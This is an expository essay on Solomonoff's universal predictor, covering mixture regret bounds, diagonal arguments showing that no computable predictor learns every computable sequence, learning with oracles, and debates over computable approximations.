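# What Universal Prediction Loses When Its Hypotheses Must Run in Limited Time

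## What does universal prediction promise?

Universal prediction is the search, within theoretical computer science, for a single method that can learn any regular pattern in a stream of data without being told what kind of pattern to expect. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed the best-known method in the early 1960s. It covers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs, and updates the weights as data arrive. Its guarantees are very strong, but no computer can run it. Researchers have therefore studied which guarantees still hold when the method, or the patterns it covers, must be computable or run within a time limit. Stating the promise exactly requires a few definitions and a one-line proof.

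### Predictors, hypotheses and mixtures

Symbols arrive one at a time, each a 0 or a 1. A *predictor* is a rule that takes the symbols seen so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol or, in the simplest cases, names one symbol. Laplace's rule of succession is an old example. If k of the first n symbols are 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is a 1, so after 1101 it gives 2/3.

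A *hypothesis* is a full account of how the data might come about. It is expressed as a probability measure μ over infinite binary sequences, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the range of hypotheses with a fair coin and a deck of cards already in order. The coin hypothesis gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The deck hypothesis allows only one sequence, such as 010101…, so it gives probability 1 to every string that begins that sequence and 0 to all others.

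Any hypothesis μ can also be used as a predictor. Conditioning μ on the data x gives μ(x1)/μ(x) as the probability that the next bit is 1. Conversely, multiplying a predictor's step-by-step probabilities gives a measure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, emphasizes this correspondence because it lets the same list of measures represent either possible sources of the data or competing predictors.

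A *mixture* is a weighted sum of hypotheses, ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …, with positive weights that add up to at most 1. For example, a mixture can give weight 1/2 each to the alternating sequence 010101… and the fair coin. It then gives the first 0 a probability of 3/4, halfway between the 1 and 1/2 that the two hypotheses assign. If the data do alternate, ordinary conditioning alone raises its probabilities for the next three correct symbols to 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18.

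No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis μ of weight w. The mixture therefore *dominates* each hypothesis, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Game theorists call this property having a grain of truth, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A distribution can easily lack this property. For example, the fair coin does not dominate the hypothesis that every bit is 1, because it gives n 1s in a row probability 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually drops below any fixed positive fraction of 1.

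### The bound on regret

*Log loss* measures a predictor's error at one step as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. If the predictor gave that symbol a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, a probability of 1 gives no loss, and a probability of 0 gives an infinite loss. The step-by-step probabilities multiply to μ(x), so the losses add up to −log μ(x). *Regret* is a predictor's total loss minus another predictor's total loss on the same data. If the first predictor's total is 12 bits and the second's is 9, the first has a regret of 3 bits.

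Now let the predictor be a mixture ξ and the rival a hypothesis μ with weight w in it. Then

regret = −log ξ(x) + log μ(x) = log [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log [μ(x)/(w·μ(x))] = log(1/w).

The inequality follows from domination, and the other steps only rearrange terms. If μ(x) = 0, the rival's loss is infinite and the bound holds trivially. The argument, which Sterkenburg sets out in this form, requires no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds on every finite sequence, including one that an adversary chose after studying the predictor.

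In the two-hypothesis example, the bound is log 2, or 1 bit. On ten alternating symbols, the alternating hypothesis loses nothing and the mixture loses 0.999 bits in total. Suppose instead that the data are 01011. The fifth symbol rules out the alternating hypothesis. The mixture had given that symbol a probability of only 1/34, so it loses 5.1 bits on that step. Its total loss is then 6 bits, compared with 5 for the coin. After that, its predictions match the coin's, so the gap stays at 1 bit.

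The same arithmetic applies to larger mixtures. A hypothesis with a 30-bit program might receive weight 2⁻³⁰, roughly one part in a billion. The mixture's total loss is then at most 30 bits more than that hypothesis's loss, however long the data. The extra loss averages at most 0.03 bits per symbol over a thousand symbols and is negligible per symbol over a billion.

If the 30-bit program outputs one definite sequence and the data follow it, the hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 30 bits. Leike uses this to limit the number of mistakes made by a predictor that always guesses the symbol it considers likelier. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had probability 1/2 or less, which adds at least 1 bit of loss, so there can be at most 30 wrong guesses. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability the mixture places on wrong symbols, summed over all time,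 is at most ln(1/w), here about 20.8. Neither bound limits when the errors occur, so the thirtieth mistake could come after a trillion correct guesses.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The 30-bit weight is based on *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can simulate every other. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce this string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as any other string of that length, but a very short program prints it. Most strings have no such program. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so these programs can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 100-bit strings.

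We can use complexity to weight an infinite list of hypotheses by giving each hypothesis μ the weight 2^−K(μ). These weights must add up to at most 1, and they do if no valid program is the beginning of another (Kraft's inequality). If coin tosses determine the bits of a program, a particular 30-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻³⁰. No two valid programs can come up on the same tosses, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

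Solomonoff's predictor uses M(x), the probability that a universal machine fed random coin tosses produces output beginning with x, and predicts by conditioning M on the data. Up to constant factors in the weights, M is a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a somewhat wider class that contains every computable hypothesis. So M dominates every computable hypothesis μ, and its regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant.

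That constant depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program that takes 30 bits on one machine may take more on another. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, because one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length. But the amount can be large, and Leike points out that this rules out any finite-time guarantee that is independent of the machine.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he proved in 1978, concerns data that a computable hypothesis μ really does generate. Write d(t) for the difference, at step t, between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the true probability according to μ. Then

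E[d(1)² + d(2)² + d(3)² + …] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ) + constant,

where E is the average over sequences drawn from μ. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound with this additive constant. It follows from the regret bound in two steps. Averaged over the source, the total regret against μ is at most K(μ) plus a constant. And at each step the squared error d(t)² is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected regret at that step, the binary case of an inequality that Li and Teng (2026) use in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Adding up the steps gives the theorem.

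Ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error for a 30-bit source is about 10.4, even over an endless sequence. The expected number of steps at which the predicted probability differs from the true one by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 1,040.

Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, infers that the predictor's errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. Hutter and colleagues say only that this is typical if the errors decline smoothly, which they need not do. Leike adds that on a single computable sequence, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate. This happens because some programs copy the sequence up to a position with a short description and then depart from it. Such programs keep a little weight at positions arbitrarily far out. The predictor therefore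 learns quickly as measured by total error, but slowly as measured by the time after which its confidence stays above a given level.

The predictor is also incomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below more and more closely, but no program can compute the predictions to a stated accuracy.

### Three meanings of success

Results in this field use "learning" for several different achievements, and a theorem about one can be false of another.

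The promise that looks weakest is that the predictor will be right from some point on. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines a predictor as learning to predict a sequence if every guess after some position is correct. The position can be unknown, and there is no limit on the number of errors before it. A predictor that always outputs 0 succeeds on a million random bits followed by 0s forever, after about half a million mistakes. The same predictor fails on a sequence that has 1s only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because its mistakes never stop, although it makes just 20 in the first million symbols. For predictors that give probabilities, the natural counterpart is that the probabilities converge to the true ones.

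Total loss counts every prediction, including early errors. Requiring it to be small makes sense only when the data are nearly predictable. On fair coin tosses, every predictor's expected loss is at least 1 bit per symbol, so its total loss grows without limit.

A predictor can have small regret against its rivals even on coin tosses. If it gives 1/2 every time, its expected loss is the lowest possible, so its expected regret against any rival is zero or less. But small regret is worth little if all the rivals are poor, and a predictor with small regret can still lose to a rival on individual sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a rival that outputs only 0s. On the all-zeros sequence, this rival has no loss, while Solomonoff's predictor has a positive but finite loss.

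The three meanings coincide when some rival with weight w predicts the data perfectly, but not otherwise. A perfect rival has zero loss, so regret of at most log(1/w) means total loss of at most log(1/w). That allows only finitely many mistakes, so the guesses are right from some point on.

The choice of loss matters too. Leike considers a source that produces 1s with probability 1/3 and a predictor that always puts the probability at 1/4. If it guesses the symbol it considers more likely, it always guesses 0. A predictor with the true probability does the same, so the first predictor's regret in mistakes is zero. Its expected regret in log loss, however, grows by about 0.025 bits per symbol, or 25,000 bits in a million symbols. Counting mistakes can also make a good predictor look worse. On random sources, the bound on a mixture's extra loss is constant for log loss but not for mistakes.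 If the best informed predictor expects L mistakes, *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) bounds the mixture's expected mistakes by L plus a term of order √L, and reports that this bound is tight.

### Limits on the source and limits on the predictor

The word "computable" has two possible places in all this. Sterkenburg keeps them apart under the names reliability and optimality.

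Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities if a computable hypothesis generates the data. A learning problem is called *realizable* when, as here, the true source is among the learner's hypotheses. Computability allows a very wide range of sources, but requiring it is still an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg regards that assumption as hard to evaluate.

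Optimality means that a regret bound holds for any data sequence, computable or not, against every predictor in a stated *reference class*, such as all predictors that a programmer could write. The statistician Schervish once remarked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. Optimality is consistent with his remark because it restricts only the competing predictors, not the data.

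Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider sequences in which every symbol appears twice in a row, as in 001100, but the choice of symbols is otherwise arbitrary. Every second symbol is then perfectly predictable, though the sequence as a whole may have no computable source. On the repeats, the error probability of Solomonoff's predictor tends to zero, but the sum of those errors can be infinite, which never happens on a computable sequence. The regret bound still holds against a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each fresh symbol and 1 to each repeat. Solomonoff's predictor must therefore offset its losses on the repeats, up to a constant, by doing better than this predictor on the fresh symbols.

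Time limits can likewise apply to the source or to the predictor. A theorem may assume that the source produces its nth symbol within n² steps without requiring the predictor to answer within n² steps, or the reverse. But if the reference class is meant to contain every predictor that anyone could use, an optimal predictor should belong to it. The mixture over all computable hypotheses does not, because it is incomputable.

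## Why can no computable predictor learn every computable sequence?

The mixture over all computable hypotheses is incomputable, and no computable predictor can replace it and still learn every computable sequence. A short proof shows that for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it fails at every step.

### The diagonal argument

The first case is a predictor that outputs one guessed symbol at a time. Legg constructs a sequence from this predictor's guesses. The first symbol is the opposite of its guess when given the empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of its guess when given all the previous symbols. This is the predictor's *diagonal sequence*.

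The diagonal sequence is computable because the predictor is computable. The predictor halts with an answer on every string, so a program that contains it can run it on the symbols printed so far, print the opposite bit, and repeat this to any length. Printing the first thousand symbols takes a thousand runs of the predictor.

The predictor gets every one of these symbols wrong. When it reads the sequence as data, it sees the same strings as it did during the construction, so it makes the same guesses, and each next symbol is the opposite of its guess. It therefore fails even the weakest test, which is to be right from some point on.

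A different predictor gets every symbol of the same sequence right. It counts the symbols so far, runs the construction for one more step and outputs the result. Every computable sequence has a perfect predictor of this kind, so the argument shows only that no single computable predictor learns all computable sequences.

When a predictor gives probabilities, the construction picks whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. For example, suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule of succession and the construction picks 1 when the probabilities are equal. Before any data, the rule gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. After 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. After 10, the probabilities are equal again, so the third symbol is 1. After 101, the probability of a 1 is 3/5, so the fourth symbol is 0. The counts of 0s and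 1s are equal after every pair, so the sequence continues as 101010… forever.

Laplace's rule never assigns the correct next symbol in this alternating sequence a probability above 1/2. Over the first ten symbols, its log loss is 11.4 bits, compared with 10 bits for a predictor that always assigns 1/2. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule cannot detect it because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s, not their order. In general, a diagonal sequence is never much more complex than the predictor it defeats.

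Adding the missing pattern lets the predictor learn that sequence, but there is still another it can't learn. If we give weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to the hypothesis 101010…, the new predictor learns the alternating sequence. It assigns probability 3/4 to a 1 as the first symbol, so its diagonal sequence begins with 0. That symbol eliminates the alternating hypothesis, leaving only Laplace's rule, and the construction continues to 01101010…. We could add this pattern too and keep going, but a program that keeps adding patterns is itself a computable predictor, so it also has a diagonal sequence that it can't learn.

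### Probabilities and coin tosses

The version with probabilities has a technical gap. A program may be able to approximate a probability to any desired accuracy but not compute it exactly. If the true value is 1/2, the approximations may never determine which symbol is less likely, and the construction could run forever without choosing one.

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) avoids the need for exact probabilities by accepting a slightly smaller guaranteed loss for the predictor. The loss at each step is the probability the predictor gives to the wrong symbol, so its total loss is the expected number of errors if it guesses at random with its stated probabilities. At each step, the construction computes a fraction within 1/6 of the predictor's probability for a 1. It makes the next symbol 0 if the fraction is at least 1/2,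 and 1 otherwise. Either way, the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability of at least 1/3, so it loses at least N/3 over the first N symbols, for every N. Over a thousand symbols, that is at least 333 expected errors, while a rival that runs the construction makes none.

The constant 1/3 depends on how accurate the approximations are. If they are accurate to within 0.01, the same argument gives a loss of at least 0.49N. It cannot give more than N/2 for every predictor, because a predictor that always gives 1/2 loses exactly N/2 on any sequence. Log loss also grows steadily, by more than 0.58 bits per step, because the correct symbol in Leshem's construction always has a probability below 2/3.

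This also explains why randomizing the guesses does not help. A predictor that tosses a coin before each guess is no longer wrong every time, but the construction can use the probability of each guess instead. Legg points out that a program can estimate this probability as accurately as desired by simulating the predictor. If the predictor would guess 1 with probability 0.9, the construction writes 0, and the guess is right one time in ten. On its own diagonal sequence, a randomized predictor can be right at most about half the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and tossing a fair coin.

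### Calibration

A more modest goal is to give probabilities that match the long-run frequencies. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian, who starts from a prior and updates it by conditioning, assigns prior probability 1 to being calibrated. This left open whether some prior is calibrated on every possible sequence, which Dawid thought doubtful but not impossible.

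Oakes (1985) settled the question on a single page in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose an adversary sees each forecast x and then sets the true chance of rain to x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and to 1 − x if x is higher. After a forecast of 30%, it rains 80% of the time, and after a forecast of 80%, it rains 20% of the time. No forecast equals the chance that follows it, so any forecast that recurs indefinitely is miscalibrated.

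Dawid and the statistician Mark Schervish published comments on the paper, Dawid's under the title "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference". The philosopher Belot credits Oakes and Dawid with an even stronger result, that no forecasting system is calibrated on every sequence even if we check only two groups of days, those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with lower forecasts. The diagonal construction illustrates this if ties go to 0 instead of 1. Laplace's rule then faces 010101…, in which it never rains on days when the forecast is 1/2 and always rains on days when the forecast is lower.

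Oakes's argument applies to any forecaster, even one that no program could run, although the adversary may then be incomputable too. Schervish's remark about nature and the computability restrictions of statisticians matters here because, if nature can be incomputable, even an incomputable forecaster can fail. The diagonal argument shows that any computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence.

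### Putnam's argument against Carnap

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction, which tried to define a "degree of confirmation", a measure of how strongly observations support a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam thought an adequate definition must meet two conditions. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of the pattern's next instance must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, at any stage, a program must be able to compute how many more instances of the pattern would bring that probability above 1/2.

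No predictor can meet both conditions. By the second condition, a program can compute how many 1s must follow any given data to bring the probability of another 1 above 1/2. A program can therefore generate a sequence by adding that many 1s and then a 0, recomputing the number each time. The predictor gives each of these added 0s a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many of them, so the first condition fails. Later presentations usually replace the second condition with the stronger requirement that the predictor be computable, which allows the simpler construction above. Solomonoff's predictor meets the first condition but not the second.

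Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the observations, so the difficulty did not apply to them. For a future theory of ordered data, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols. This excludes Putnam's example of a law that every prime-numbered position is red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, whereas Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, at least for deterministic laws. A computer can list all of these, and the diagonal sequence built against a predictor that learns every one of them falls outside the class.

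Putnam argued that the hypothetico-deductive method could succeed where Carnap's could not. At each stage, a scientist using it accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that agrees with all the data, and so will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg argues that this gives the method no advantage over a Bayesian one, and this seems right. If a program supplies the proposals, the whole method is a computable predictor, so it never proposes its own diagonal sequence. If people supply them, the method is not a complete procedure, and a Bayesian could add the same proposals to a mixture.

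### The missing list

Putnam's method needs a list of hypotheses, and so does a mixture. The diagonal argument means that no program can supply a complete one.

We can list all programs in order of length, but some never halt on certain inputs and so don't define predictors. We need a list of only the *total* programs, which halt on every input. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives the standard proof that no such list is computable. If a program could list all the computable binary sequences as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, we could build a new sequence whose nth symbol is the opposite of the nth symbol of Sₙ. This sequence would be computable, but it would differ from every sequence on the list.

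A class of sequences is learnable by a predictor that always halts if and only if some computable list includes every sequence in the class. Given such a list, a predictor can find the first sequence on it that agrees with the data and output that sequence's next symbol. Belot calls this learning by enumeration. It works because only finitely many wrong sequences come before the true one, and the data eventually rule out each of them.

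Conversely, any such predictor yields a list of sequences, one for each finite string, made by extending the string forever with whatever the predictor guesses next. If the predictor makes its last error on a sequence at position 500, then extending the first 500 symbols in this way reproduces the whole sequence. Every sequence that the predictor learns is therefore on the list. So a computable predictor that learned every computable sequence would yield a computable list of them all, which cannot exist.

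Filtering the list of programs does not solve the problem, because a program that has produced no output after a million steps may produce it on the next step or never. The predictor may wait forever, or it may stop after a fixed time and reject the program that generates the data. A time limit on the hypotheses removes this difficulty by fixing how long the predictor has to wait.

### Finding a program and predicting the next value

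In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold studied a more demanding task, *identification in the limit*. The learner sees the values of a computable function, which may be any whole numbers, one by one and proposes a program after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that computes the function. The Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš studied *next-value prediction*, in which the learner succeeds if its predictions are all correct from some point on. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) credit Putnam with informally anticipating several of the early results.

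*Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) describes an algorithm that learns to predict every function computable within a given time bound, up to a constant factor, but it cannot detect when it has stopped making errors.

Identifying the functions in a class can be easier than predicting them, even though a learner with the right program can run it to get the next value. One example is the class of functions whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can identify any of these from a single observation. Zeugmann and Zilles prove, however, that no computable list contains all of them. We can shift any computable function one place along and put a suitable program number in front, so removing the first value from each function in such a list would give a list of all computable functions, which cannot exist. By the equivalence above,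 which also holds for whole numbers, no predictor that always halts can learn to predict the whole class. The obvious predictor runs the program named by the first value, but if the data come from outside the class, that program may never halt.

A predictor that sometimes fails to halt can therefore learn more. Belot surveys classes of binary sequences that computable learners can extrapolate only by methods other than enumeration. A computable Bayesian learner can extrapolate them too, but in general it does not become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it receives.

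Still, no such predictor can learn every computable sequence. If one did, we could start from any string, search through longer and longer extensions until the predictor halts on one, and append the opposite of its prediction to that extension. The search must end because the predictor learns the sequence that continues the string with 0s forever, so it must eventually make a prediction on it. Repeating the search gives a computable sequence on which the predictor errs infinitely often, so it fails to learn that sequence.

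Identification has a similar limit. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues give an example with two classes of functions in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*. The first class contains the functions whose value at 17 is the number of a program for the function, and the second contains the functions that are 0 from some point on. A computable learner can identify every function in either class alone, but no computable learner can identify every function in the two classes combined.

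### How strong an oracle would be enough?

We can measure how far these tasks lie beyond computation by giving the learner an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about membership in a fixed set. An oracle for the halting problem determines whether a program halts on an input, and it is enough for both tasks. Gold's learner names the first program that halts with the right value on every input so far. Each wrong program ahead of the correct one eventually gives a wrong value or fails to halt, and the oracle identifies the runs that would never end. To predict, the learner also checks that the program halts on the next input.

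This learner never stops querying its oracle, even after it has found the right program. Fortnow and colleagues prove that a learner cannot identify every computable function with only finitely many queries to the halting oracle. If the number of queries has a fixed limit, no oracle is enough.

But the halting oracle is stronger than necessary. Adleman and Blum (1991) proved in *Inductive inference and unsolvability* that identifying every computable function is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program is total, and strictly easier than the halting problem. As Fortnow and colleagues state the result, the oracles that allow identification are exactly the *high* ones. Martin proved that an oracle is high if a program using it can compute a function g that eventually exceeds every computable function.

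Such a function g works as a universal time limit. Jockusch (1972), in *Degrees in Which the Recursive Sets Are Uniformly Recursive*, used it to list all the computable functions. The list has an entry for each program and each whole number i. The entry runs the program on input n for at most g(n) + i steps and returns its output. If the program ever exceeds this limit, the entry returns 0 for that input and all later ones. Every entry is therefore a total function. If a program is total, its running time is a computable function of n, so g(n) exceeds it for all but finitely many n. A large enough i covers those exceptions, so the program's function appears on the list.

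In *Computable analogs of other cardinal characteristics*, Ongay-Valverde and Tveite (2017) use a list of this kind to predict every computable function by enumeration. For functions with whole-number values, a high oracle is also necessary if the predictor must answer at every position. Extending every finite string with the predictor's guesses gives a list that includes all the computable functions, and Jockusch shows that any such list yields a fast-growing g. We can let g(n) be the largest value that any of the first n functions on the list takes at n. Ongay-Valverde and Tveite prove that some weaker oracles suffice if the predictor may skip positions, as long as it makes infinitely many predictions.

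A weaker oracle is enough for binary sequences. Jockusch shows that an oracle can produce a list containing all the computable ones, possibly along with others, exactly when it is high or can compute a complete extension of Peano arithmetic. Such an extension is a consistent theory that includes the standard axioms for whole numbers and contains either each statement about them or its negation. For any program and input, we can check whether the theory contains the statement that the program outputs 1. The answer is correct if the program halts and may be arbitrary if it doesn't, but we always get one, so every program gives a complete sequence of 0s and 1s. This method doesn't reveal which programs halt, but a predictor that learns by enumeration doesn't need to know.

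Since a list and a predictor are equivalent, the same oracles are exactly the ones that let one predictor learn every computable binary sequence. Some of them are *low*, meaning that the halting problem for programs with access to the oracle is no harder than the ordinary one. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem. Fortnow and colleagues found that a low oracle can also suffice for a relaxed form of identification, in which the learner may keep changing its program forever as long as all but finitely many of its choices are correct.

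## Does approximating Solomonoff's predictor recover what is lost?

A program can list a class of hypotheses that includes every computable one, though no program can list the computable ones alone. Solomonoff pointed towards this wider class in his 1964 paper, and Leonid Levin defined it rigorously around 1970. The class includes Solomonoff's own mixture, and programs can approximate every member of it. Researchers disagree about how useful these approximations are for prediction.

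### A class that contains its own mixture

Sterkenburg explains Levin's idea by analogy with ordinary functions. Given a list f₁, f₂, f₃… of functions that always return an answer, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from every function on the list. If the list instead covers all programs, including those that never halt on some inputs, it also contains a program for g, say at number k. On input k, that program must compute its own answer and add 1, so it runs forever. There is no contradiction, because g has no value at k.

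Levin did the same for probabilities. Suppose a machine reads coin tosses and prints symbols that it cannot erase. It prints a 1 and then reads a toss. After heads, it prints 0s forever. After tails, it reads a second toss, then prints 1s forever if that toss is heads and nothing more if it is tails. If ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, then ν(1) = 1, ν(10) = 1/2 and ν(11) = 1/4. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the output stops after one symbol. Such a function is a *semimeasure*. It satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), while for a measure the two sides are equal.

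A program can approximate ν(x) from below by running the machine on more and more toss sequences for more and more steps. Whenever it finds a sequence of k tosses that is just enough to produce output beginning with x, it adds 2⁻ᵏ to its total. The total never falls, and it approaches ν(x). But the program cannot compute how far the total is below ν(x), because a machine that has printed nothing so far may still print something later. A function that can be approximated from below in this way is called *lower semicomputable*. Levin proved that these machines yield exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so a list of the machines is also a list of those semimeasures.

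A mixture over this list is in the same class, because adding up the weighted approximations gives a rising approximation of the mixture. The class therefore has a universal member, M, which dominates all the others, while the class of computable measures has no universal member.

M avoids the diagonal argument only because it is incomputable. It learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do.

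### Predictions are harder to approximate

Predicting the next bit requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall even though the estimates of both numbers only rise. Suppose that after an hour of computing, the estimates are 0.006 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), so the estimated probability of a 1 is 60%. In the second hour, the search finds more programs that print x followed by a 0. The estimate of M(x) rises to 0.020, and the estimated probability of a 1 falls to 30%.

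This does not rule out another method whose estimates of the ratio only rise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, first proved that no such method exists, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof based on Putnam's argument against Carnap. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates of the probability of a 1 after any data. We run it on the data 1, 11, 111 and so on in turn, a few steps at a time, until one of the estimates passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the sequence of all 1s is computable and Solomonoff's predictor learns it. Since the estimates never fall, the true probability for that data is also above 1/2.

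So the search finds a number of 1s that brings the probability above 1/2, which is just what Putnam's construction needs. We write down that many 1s and a single 0, then search again from there and repeat. As before, the result is a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn, because it gives each 0 a probability below 1/2. The rising estimates therefore cannot exist. If the estimates can fall again, the construction fails, because the search may stop at a run of 1s after which the predictor in fact gives 0 a probability above 1/2.

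Leike and Hutter's own proof uses sequences in which every symbol appears twice. If rising estimates existed, the class would include a rival that copies M's probabilities on the fresh symbols and gives probability 1 to every repeat. M would dominate this rival, so M's probabilities for the repeats, multiplied together, could never fall below some positive constant. But on one such sequence M's probability for the repeat drops below 1 by a fixed amount again and again, and the product tends to zero. (M can do this without favouring the wrong symbol, because a semimeasure can leave probability unassigned.)

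Turning M into a proper measure doesn't help. Solomonoff's normalization rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1. A lower bound on one probability then gives an upper bound on the other. So if the normalized version were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. Another way to get a measure is to discard every program whose output eventually stops, but Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines the result is even further from computable than M's predictions are.

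### What a forecaster can do today

M's predictions are *limit computable*, which means that some program produces estimates that converge to the right value, though they may rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

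A forecaster who must announce a probability before the next symbol arrives has to stop computing at some point. Sterkenburg points out that there are two ways to choose that point. The forecaster can follow a computable rule, such as running the program for n² steps after n symbols. The program and the rule together then form a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence like any other. Or the forecaster can choose in some incomputable way, but then the forecaster is no longer approximating the ideal by computation alone.

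No limit-computable predictor, including M, is the best of all limit-computable predictors. For each one, a diagonal construction with access to a halting oracle gives a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability. The semimeasures have a universal member, but there is none among the predictions they give.

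Sterkenburg also asks what we gain by using semimeasures. If we accept an incomputable predictor, the plain mixture over all computable measures is simpler, gives proper probabilities and also learns every computable source.

### A standard to aim for

Defenders of Solomonoff's predictor mostly accept all this and value the predictor as an ideal. In 1997 Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Some philosophers similarly treat norms of rationality as standards that limited reasoners can approach but not meet. Leike and Hutter require, at minimum, that such an ideal be limit computable, since an ordinary computer can approach nothing beyond that level. M meets this condition. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) also stresses that computable functions can approximate M increasingly well. The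 usual method limits the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, then raises those limits. Speed priors instead give slow programs less weight.

No computable approximation recovers universality, the one property that distinguished Solomonoff's predictor. Every such approximation fails to predict some computable sequences, and raising its computational limits only changes which ones.

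I think the best reply is that each approximation keeps part of the ideal predictor's guarantee. Suppose the limits leave enough room for a 30-bit program to print its first million symbols. On those symbols the truncated mixture loses at most 30 bits, the same bound that holds for the ideal. And for every computable source there are limits large enough to include it. Sterkenburg discusses a related idea from Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, who distinguish a particular method from an "architecture" for building methods. The Bayesian architecture is universal in the sense that for any computable pattern, some computable Bayesian method learns it, but we lose the single method that works for all of them. Kelly and colleagues doubted that it makes sense to endorse an architecture while calling every method built from it inadequate. Sterkenburg objects that the resulting advice, to include as many hypotheses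 as possible, offers little guidance and doesn't help us tell which of two approximations will predict better next week.

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth raised a different problem, which Sterkenburg also takes up. Each universal machine gives its own version of Solomonoff's predictor, and two versions can disagree sharply at first. Defenders reply that the versions dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge when the data come from a computable source. When critics object that the predictor is incomputable, defenders reply that we can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot give both replies, because approximations need not dominate one another.

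The disagreement can last forever. Suppose one computable predictor divides its weight equally between the fair coin and the sequence 010101…, and another divides it equally between the fair coin and the sequence of all 1s. If the data are 010101…, the first predictor soon becomes almost certain of each symbol. The second rules out the all-1s sequence at the first symbol and gives each later symbol probability 1/2. If we required acceptable approximations to dominate one another, any computable sequence given probability zero by one would have to be given probability zero by all of them, and each approximation has such a sequence.

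I think a defender can only partly answer this by saying that M remains the real prior and that the approximation is just a tool for calculating it, as when an engineer uses 3.1416 for π. The engineer knows that the error is below 0.00001, but approximations to M's predictions come with no such bound. The forecasts also come from the approximation, whatever the forecaster regards as the real prior.

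Even the ideal predictor does not always converge to the true probabilities. Hutter and Muchnik found a sequence that passes every computable test for fair coin tosses, but on which a version of the predictor fails to converge. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends this result to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition, and considers it a further reason to doubt that the predictor is a gold standard. This objection is fairly weak, because the source produces such sequences with probability zero.

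### Is everything an approximation?

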